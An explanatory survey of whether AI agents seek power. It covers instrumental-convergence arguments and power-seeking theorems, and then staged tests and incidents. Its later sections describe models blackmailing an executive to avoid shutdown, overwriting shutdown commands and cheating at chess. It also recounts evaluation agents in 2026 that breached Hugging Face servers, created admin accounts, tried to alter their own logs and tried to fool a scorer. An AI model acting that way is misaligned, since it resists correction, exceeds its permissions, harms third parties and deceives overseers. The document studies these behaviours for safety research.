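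In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses. Preferences can be incomplete, for instance. A man may have no preference between a job in Paris and one in Rome, and still have none when Paris offers slightly more money. He could then trade the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, and the Rome job for the original Paris job, and end up worse off. He can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one he has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a more formal rule of this kind from Petersen, and mentions Bales's argument that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and few benefits. Defenders of the theorems answer that they meant only the weaker claim that avoiding particular kinds of self-defeating choice goes with particular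 kinds of coherence.

Even if the step worked, we would learn little from it about what a system would do. A utility function can favour almost anything, including finishing the current reply and then stopping. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise argues that we can infer little from coherence alone about which goals advanced AI systems are likely to pursue. A satellite navigation system steers toward an outcome quite coherently when it reroutes a driver around a traffic jam. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues observe in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that such systems are somewhat goal-directed but have no drive to preserve themselves.

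Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to critics, including Rohin Shah, that coherence arguments still imply some pressure toward goal-directedness. This pressure could come from developers, who would rather sell agents that don't contradict themselves, or from a system that notices its own losses and can change itself. This is plausible, but the strength of the pressure is an empirical question, and it might favour systems that consistently pursue their users' goals over systems with far-reaching goals of their own. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) counts coherence theorems as one kind of evidence for goal-directedness, but notes that researchers dispute how far the theorems apply to future systems.

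### Assigned and lasting goals

The experiments on blocks and investment funds concern *assigned goals*, which someone gives a system for a task. A *lasting goal* would stay with a system across tasks and instructions, probably because the system had acquired it in training. Both Everitt and colleagues and Arike and colleagues say they did not test for goals that models acquire in training.

The two kinds of goal can interfere with each other. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have taught the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. If so, a low score would show weak pursuit of the assigned goal but would not measure how strongly the model pursued brevity, so a low-scoring model could still be very goal-directed.

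Arike and colleagues were partly interested in whether an assigned goal could become a lasting one. They use "intrinsification" for cases where a means to a system's original goal, such as making money, becomes a permanent objective. Some of their agents acting as fund managers kept pursuing profit after they should have stopped, which looks like an early sign of intrinsification. But this happened within a single running text, and the evidence suggests that the agents were largely copying what was in it.

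In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then replaced the system prompt with one asking for low emissions, as if it had been there from the start. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched to the new goal. Profit had entered through the original prompt and the record of earlier trades, and a fresh session with the new prompt would probably have shown no trace of it, so this result doesn't establish that the first two had made profit their own goal.

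To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to vary the task, the instructions and the user, start each trial without a record of earlier ones, and look for an outcome that the system keeps favouring. Arike and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to, which suggests that some may have such goals. A lasting goal need not be large or sinister. If a coding agent steered every project toward one company's hosting service, regardless of the user or the request, we would predict its behaviour better by assuming it preferred that service, even if each recommendation looked reasonable.

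## Does pursuing goals lead a system to seek power?

A coding agent that steered every project toward one hosting service would have a lasting goal. It might also collect passwords, ask for wider permissions or try to avoid being replaced. The main reason to think so is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Having more access and staying in operation would help the agent promote the hosting service.

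### Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) but thought the word "drive" wrongly suggested an inner urge. He noted that people have no drive to file tax returns, but people with very different aims find it useful to file them because it keeps them out of trouble.

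Bostrom's argument about survival has five steps:

1. An agent has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and this goal extends some way into the future.
2. If the agent still exists later, it can often do things that make the goal more likely to be achieved.
3. It therefore has a reason to go on existing, even if it places no value on its own survival.
4. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise such reasons and act on them.
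5. The same reasoning applies to a wide range of final goals and situations, so we can expect many intelligent agents to try to survive, even if we don't know what they ultimately want.

He gives similar arguments for four other intermediate goals: keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He combines them with the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If this is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent system would give up a silly or harmful goal.

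Bostrom himself mentions several exceptions. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own. An agent without efficient technology for expanding may use more resources in expanding than it gains, and an agent with rivals of similar strength may find that they have already taken the resources. He reserves his strongest prediction, unlimited acquisition of resources, mainly for a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals.

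In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent isn't irrational just because it changes its goal. For example, a man who gives up on running a marathon and stops training is not neglecting the means to any goal he still has. But a father offered a pill that would make him stop caring about his children has a reason to refuse it now, while he still cares. So an agent might resist a change to its goals even if allowing the change wouldn't be irrational.

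*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is making an outcome more likely, which fits the goal of winning an election better than the goal of being a good friend.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the claim a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's situation as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest possible total reward. As in Q-learning, a number γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

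They understand power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They measure the power of a state by averaging, over many possible reward functions, the best total an agent could obtain from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function, V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

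Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it enters a cradle that switches it off permanently. If it goes right, it enters a hall with three rooms and stays forever in whichever one it picks. The rewards for the cradle and for each room are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The cradle offers one draw, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. From the hall, the robot can choose the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, so the hall's power is 3/4.

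Now suppose the robot's goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so only the place where it ends up matters. There are four such places, each equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are to the right, so the best one is there three times in four. This holds for any reward distribution, as long as all four rewards come from the same one and ties are impossible.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions without assuming that rewards are random. They take any reward function, reassign its rewards to states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each action. Suppose the cradle is worth 10 and the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1, so the robot goes left. If we swap the cradle's reward with that of any of the three rooms, the robot goes right instead. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four places, 18 put the 10 in a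 room, so three times as many send the robot right as left.

Their general result requires a symmetry: once we relabel the states, everything the agent could do after one action must have a counterpart among the things it could do after the other. For example, staying in a room forever is the counterpart of staying in the cradle forever. When this condition holds, and the agent can't reach the same states in some other way, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the reassigned reward functions as the other action. That action also tends to lead to states with more power.

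Few environments are this symmetrical, so Turner and colleagues prove a version for agents that maximise long-run average reward, comparing only the places or loops where an agent could end up. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so they conclude that such agents tend to avoid it. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game is over. If he goes another way, he could end up in any of thousands of places or loops, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

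The theorem does not show that any real system will behave like this. It concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It also counts every reassignment of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose a good reward function. If an engineer gives the cradle the highest reward, an optimal robot will go left every time, even though 18 other assignments would have sent it right. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but don't prove it. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

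### From optimal policies to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumptions that the agent is optimal and can observe its whole environment. It found that decision-making procedures tend to seek power if they are "retargetable", which roughly means that we can redirect their choices by changing something such as the reward function. The swap that sent the robot right is one example. More settings lead the robot to a room than to the cradle, even if it chooses imperfectly.

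Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens when training has narrowed the possible goals. They assume that an agent learns some goal in training, though not necessarily the one its designers rewarded. They then consider the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

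In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent faces a new choice between shutting down and carrying on. They assume that during training it encountered none of the states it can now reach. A goal therefore stays just as compatible with training if we swap the rewards of these states, and the argument about the cradle applies again. If there are *n* states that the agent can keep returning to, and it gives enough weight to the future, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. This is three-quarters for three such states and 99% for 99.

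Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax, including that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with training, and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation.

The assumption of a random choice matters most, and it is hard to believe. A learned goal is more likely to be a general pattern than a separate reward for each state. When the coin moved, for example, the CoinRun agent kept running to the end rather than acquiring random preferences. Other agents might carry what they had learned into a new company, and *n*/(*n* + 1) would then be a poor estimate of how often they resist. It could be too high for an agent that had learned to stop when told to, and too low for one that had learned to keep working no matter what.

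### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random and assumes only that it is instrumentally rational. Gallow found that such an agent has some biases, including towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. A third is towards keeping its options open, according to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Gallow does not think that power-seeking is itself a convergent goal. He also warns that some definitions of "power" make it useful by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, the thesis that it is useful is easy to establish but uninteresting.

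Thorstad objects that the theorems make almost no assumptions about the people who design AI systems. He says the theorems show at most that designers should apply some judgment, but we want to know what is likely to happen when they do. He thinks we shouldn't expect strong conclusions from premises this weak. He also objects that the agents in the models are supposed to be clever enough to take control from a resisting humanity, but are too simple to represent the reasons against doing so.

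This second complaint is less convincing. Turner and colleagues model optimal behaviour, and even a very sophisticated agent might behave optimally for some reward function. An agent can also understand a reason without caring about it, as many human criminals do. But the complaint is fair if someone assumes, without argument, that a real system will be as indifferent as the modelled agent.

### Tarsney on absolute and relative power

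Tarsney agrees with critics that nobody had given a satisfactory general argument for convergent power-seeking, but he thinks the idea contains some truth. He uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices, chance sometimes determines what happens next, and each path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and the framework does not require rewards that accumulate over time.

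Tarsney assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals, so he chooses its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome, and excludes only agents that find all outcomes equally good. The agent's power depends on which probabilities it can give to the various outcomes. He compares positions in four ways and proves how such an agent would choose in each case.

| What the more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
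|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and more | More likely than not to take it |
| A way to improve on everything the other offers, whatever one wants | Almost certain to take it |
| Everything the other offers with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to take it as not |
| A way to improve on all of the relabelled options, whatever one wants | More likely than not to take it |

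With some idealisation, survival belongs in the first row, because an agent that survives can choose to do nothing, and so achieve whatever it would have achieved by being destroyed. Money, energy and computing power nearly fit the second row, because they help with most aims. Tarsney adds that agents may take risks or make sacrifices to reach such positions.

But real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and then perhaps none of the four comparisons applies. Suppose a company is choosing among three job candidates by lot. One position would let a manager veto one candidate, leaving the other two with equal chances. Another would let her boost one candidate's chance to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. If she finds one candidate unacceptable and the others equally good, she should prefer the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost gives her only an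 80% chance of one. If only one candidate is acceptable, she should prefer the boost, which gives her a 60% chance rather than 50%. We need to know something about what she wants before we can say which position has more power in a way that predicts her choice.

Tarsney proves that this problem is general. No complete ranking of positions by power will predict, for every pair, which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. An agent that is satisfied with most outcomes mainly wants to avoid the worst ones, while an agent that is hard to please mainly wants to make its few favourites more likely.

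The incompleteness matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent that could get it would usually be tempted to try, unless its prospects were already very good or it had a great deal to lose by trying.

If only relative power is available, the instrumental convergence thesis predicts much less. In a world with many strong agents, like ours, even the most powerful individual can't control everything, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the world will be like once it contains capable agents, which no theorem about goals can settle. We should take the thesis much more seriously if one system could quickly become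 far stronger than everyone else than if thousands of systems of similar strength keep one another in check.

One agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but if any one of them asked for something different, the others would give way. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and no one is worse off. But when agents want different things and won't give way, power is at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can get what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

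Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He suggests that some agents might be averse to seeking power, but that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than a desire for power. We usually do know something, though. Developers can train systems to ask before taking control of anything, and if the training works, an aversion to power may be much more common than we would expect if we knew nothing about them.

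### How much power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a question of degree that Tarsney's analysis leaves open. He separates three claims. The weakest is that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future. The usual argument for catastrophe, which Joe Carlsmith has set out in detail, depends on the strongest claim.

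Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI system that found power useful might have other goals that limit what it would do to get power. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong values, but this alone would give it no reason to overthrow anyone.

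He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the robot's case, the cradle could offer ten different dreams, and the robot could stay in whichever it prefers. It could then end up in any of 13 places, ten of them in the cradle. By the earlier reasoning, it would go left ten times out of 13, although nothing important has changed.

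Thorstad argues that if the theorem's defenders accept this result, they must also accept that we could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If they instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability, but it doesn't affect the first two rows of Tarsney's table. An agent that keeps every option it had and gains another can't be worse off, whatever its goals and however we count the outcomes. A defender could also say that staying in existence lets an agent bring about things that really differ, unlike the dreams. But that is a judgment about which goals agents are likely to have, and it doesn't come from the theorem.

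Thorstad is less persuasive when he argues that capable systems will understand what people want. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model's answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an absurd plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do on its own in the middle of a long task. Testing how agents behave is a better way to find out.

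Thorstad says only that the leading arguments have not established the strongest claim. An agent that stopped well short of taking over the world could still do great damage by refusing to shut down or taking other people's computers. The bank example is no reassurance about an agent that lacks Thorstad's scruples.

### From having a goal to seeking power

The argument from goals to power needs several further conditions, and an agent can be clearly goal-directed without meeting all of them.

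An agent has to plan far enough ahead to benefit from power. Turner and colleagues note that if an agent cares only about its next reward, and rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to choose the path with more options or the one with fewer. Suppose the hall in the robot example also has a random reward between 0 and 1. The probability that going right is better is then 1/2 + γ/4, which is 50% if γ is 0, 62.5% if γ is 0.5 and 72.5% if γ is 0.9.

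A program that buys advertising space could fail this condition. Suppose it chooses each bid to maximise the expected profit from that one auction, and changes its bids when customers' behaviour changes. It is goal-directed, but it has no reason to save money for a better opportunity tomorrow or to drive a competitor out of business, because it ignores profit from later auctions.

More power must also help achieve the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts power-seeking from systems with "broadly-scoped" goals that people don't want them to have. Suppose a coding agent has to repair one login test, can plan many steps ahead, and has the password to an account where it could rent a thousand servers. Renting them wouldn't improve a one-line correction. If each step also carries a penalty, the agent's best plan is to make the correction, run the test and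 stop.

Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it may keep acquiring resources indefinitely, although its goal looks modest. So even a small task is safe in this respect only if the agent has a reason to stop.

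The agent must also have options that would gain it power. A chess engine plans many moves ahead, and a faster computer would help it win, but it chooses only among legal moves and models only the board, so internet access would not change its play. The same access would give a language-model agent more options, because it can represent web pages, accounts and other people's computers and use tools to affect them.

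Finally, the agent must have no other goals or constraints that outweigh its reasons to seek power. Suppose an investment program plans years ahead, aims to make as much money as possible and can buy any share on the market. It would profit from controlling a few companies and directing their business to others in its portfolio, but it discards any trade that would give it more than 5% of a company's shares. The program is goal-directed and gathers money, which is a kind of power, but it doesn't gain control of companies by buying their shares.

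The program might obey the wording of such a constraint and still gain much of the influence the rule was meant to prevent, for example by buying 5% of a company and 5% of each of the company's largest shareholders. It could find this strategy by searching for the most profitable trades the rule allows, without any special interest in power.

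## What have tests and incidents shown about power-seeking by AI agents?

By finding a loophole, as the investment program might, an agent can gain power that its designers meant to keep from it. Researchers have staged temptations to see whether language-model agents do anything similar. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and nobody had staged that. Four questions help to sort these cases:

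- Did the system exceed its permission?
- Was it pursuing the task that someone had assigned?
- Was it *reward hacking*, meaning scoring well on a test or training signal without doing the intended task?
- Did it seek resources, or freedom from control, for later use?

A student who copies from her neighbour in an exam does something she isn't allowed to do and gets marks she hasn't earned, but nobody would say she was seeking power. Under the working definition, an agent seeks power only if the answer to the last question is yes.

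### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 language models in a fictional company and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known scenario, the model ran an email account and could read all the company's messages. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Models from several developers tried to blackmail the executive to prevent the shutdown.

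*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's post as study material. Anthropic compared the models to a trusted employee who turns against the company. It attributed the blackmail to deliberate strategy, not confusion, and took the similar results in models from different developers as a sign of a fundamental risk. It also said it knew of no such case in real use.

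On its face, the blackmail was power-seeking. Nobody had authorised it, so the models exceeded their permission. There was no score to cheat on. They could keep pursuing their goal by staying in operation, which is the kind of reason Bostrom's argument predicts.

But the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Anthropic acknowledges this in its supplementary material, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out. The test therefore shows that models can produce blackmail when a story leads them to it, but it gives little idea of how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

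### Shutdown and chess

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, of whether models would let someone switch them off. The researchers gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Some models overwrote the shutdown command.

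Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained much of the result. The model had been told both to solve the problems and to accept being shut down. On this reading, a model that avoided shutdown to finish the problems was putting one instruction ahead of the other, not rebelling. This explanation fits less well with the runs in which, as Summerfield and colleagues note, models overwrote the shutdown command despite an explicit instruction not to.

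*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people might base on such tests. The mildest is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The next is that some leading future systems probably will too without substantial intervention. The strongest is that some will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results bear mainly on the mildest claim, and most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

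In another experiment, models played chess against Stockfish, a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 was cheating. But they object that the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. They say it might simply have played badly.

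Cheating at chess is a clear case of reward hacking, but a model that moves its opponent's king gains nothing it can use after the game. Researchers still often treat such cheating as a sign of power-seeking.

### Lessons from a Chimp

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, which are goals that differ from what a system's developers or users intend.

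A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Reports like this convinced many researchers that apes could master language. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. He also suggested that Nim might simply have learned that signing a lot brought food and tickles.

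Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming repeats several of these mistakes. Much of it relies on anecdotes. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the TaskRabbit website into solving a puzzle meant to keep out robots. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation, such as conflicting instructions. For example, a model may be told both to keep answering questions and to shut itself down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, where someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, its wavering over shutdown has little to do with survival.

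They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", because a model can play many characters. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly may never hurt anyone offstage. This comparison is less reassuring for a system with tools, because if an agent sends a threatening email while playing a part, the recipient has still been threatened.

Some people therefore argue that a harmful act matters whatever its motive. Summerfield and colleagues consider a version of this argument, that a model capable of scheming is a significant risk even if it has no tendency to scheme. They agree that capability alone creates a risk, but one of a different order, because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do."

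The victim's loss is the same whether a model does harm because its instructions were muddled or because it has learned to pursue something else, but the remedy may differ. Clearer instructions should help in the first case but may not in the second. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had fairly clear instructions.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to use the flaw specified in its task to retrieve a piece of secret data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

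Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these found it could leave notes in a software store that all the agents shared, and it asked for ideas there. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages in the store.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents divided up work, and some gave orders to others.

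The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct secret for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and reject a secret obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the secrets. Instead they spent days on ways to fool the check they expected.

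In one line of this work, agents gained wide access to Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's software. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents only on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company had missed many earlier signs. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

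### Did the agents know?

Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding this limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another found that it could email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. One vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked complied, although it was working from a computer that the agents had broken into. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

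The breach therefore avoids some of the objections to the staged tests. No researcher had written a scenario that pointed agents towards Hugging Face, and some figures help to identify the cause. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were also more likely to join in.

OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments with its products' instructions and harness, the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold. Summerfield and colleagues would expect instructions to matter this much. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

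### What were they after?

OpenAI treats the incident as reward hacking, in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR agrees that they were cheating but thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
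|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An order from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for around 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to check these classifications closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

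METR's reading is still more convincing because the agents could already produce the correct secrets, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. They lacked a way to make a false success look real. Some hoped that part of the scorer was running on Hugging Face's computers.

A developer can protect an answer key by keeping it offline. But if agents want to know how they will be judged, they may target any company that might hold a clue, including one with no connection to the test.

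At first the agents mostly pursued the assigned task, and many continued to want to pass. But the task was to attack one program through one flaw, and most of their later work had nothing to do with that. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that the others could learn something about the scorer.

OpenAI traces much of this to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating, and probing of the surrounding system, became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. It had also trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to improvised channels. These behaviors look like lasting tendencies, since nobody asked for them in the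 ExploitGym instructions.

### Did they seek power?

The agents obtained login details, administrator rights and a rented computer that they used as a base, and shared them before anyone had decided what to use them for. According to METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. This behavior fits the working definition of power-seeking.

Some of the access also outlasted the agents that had gained it. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found keys that earlier agents had left behind. They regained administrator access and took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. This doesn't show that the earlier agents had planned for successors, but the effect was much the same as if they had.

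However, the agents' aims seem to have stayed narrow. They tried hard to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small successful tests of this. Both investigations found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, with little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. Nor did the agents try to survive for its own sake. One with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run for an experiment because it believed its chance of passing was already close to zero. This fits Bostrom's reasoning that an agent has reason to survive only as long as survival serves its goal.

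In Thorstad's terms, the incident supports the claim that agents will sometimes pursue things that are useful for many goals. It provides very little evidence about whether they would pursue them far enough to take control from humanity. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The evidence has other limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied.

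The next table applies the four questions to the breach and the staged tests. The answers are judgments, and some are uncertain because of the prompts used in the tests.

| Case | Exceeded permission? | Pursued the assigned task? | Reward hacking? | Sought resources or freedom for later use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test | Yes | Probably, by forbidden means | No | Yes, in a scenario that invited it |
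| Shutdown test | Disputed | Yes, it kept solving problems | Not clearly | Only to finish the problems, as far as we know |
| Chess test | Yes, if the rules of chess applied | It pursued a win, but not by playing chess | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Only partly | Yes | Yes, mainly to cheat on the test |

### Other incidents of 2026

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents besides the breach, across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

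The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cyber tests. This is more informative than an anecdote because it includes the total number of runs, which shows that at most about one in six went beyond its permission. But the count covers any action taken without permission, whether or not it suggests power-seeking. An agent that looks up an answer on a forbidden website would add one to the count, and so would an agent that stores away a stolen password.

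METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

### "Autonomous", "rogue" and "accidental"

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's description of an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) refers to an "autonomous AI-agent system". "Autonomous" is accurate in the working sense, since no person directed the steps, even though many agents were taking orders from other agents. The word would have been equally accurate if the agents had done exactly what OpenAI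 wanted.

"Rogue" suggests a system that has turned against the people in charge of it. The agents used a computer hosted by the cloud company Modal as a base, and Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that "the rogue agent" had used it. Willison (2026) quotes this on his blog under the label "accidental-cyberattacks". The agents did defy their instructions, but they were trying to pass OpenAI's own test.

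"Accidental" fairly describes OpenAI's role, because the company intended none of this. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But the word poorly describes what the agents did, because breaking into 41 servers takes a lot of deliberate work.

In July, Fortune (2026) used the heading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", but the agents' reasoning, which METR published four weeks later, shows that many of them knew the attack lay outside their task. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped to reconstruct the attack and thought that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". He may well have been right about that.

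## Are agentic systems dangerous because they are agentic?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued goals, worked without supervision and used powerful tools, which might suggest that they did harm because they were agents. Four Hugging Face researchers had made a general argument of this kind seventeen months earlier. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people increases as they hand over more control to an AI agent, and that nobody should build the most autonomous kind.

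### The control people give up

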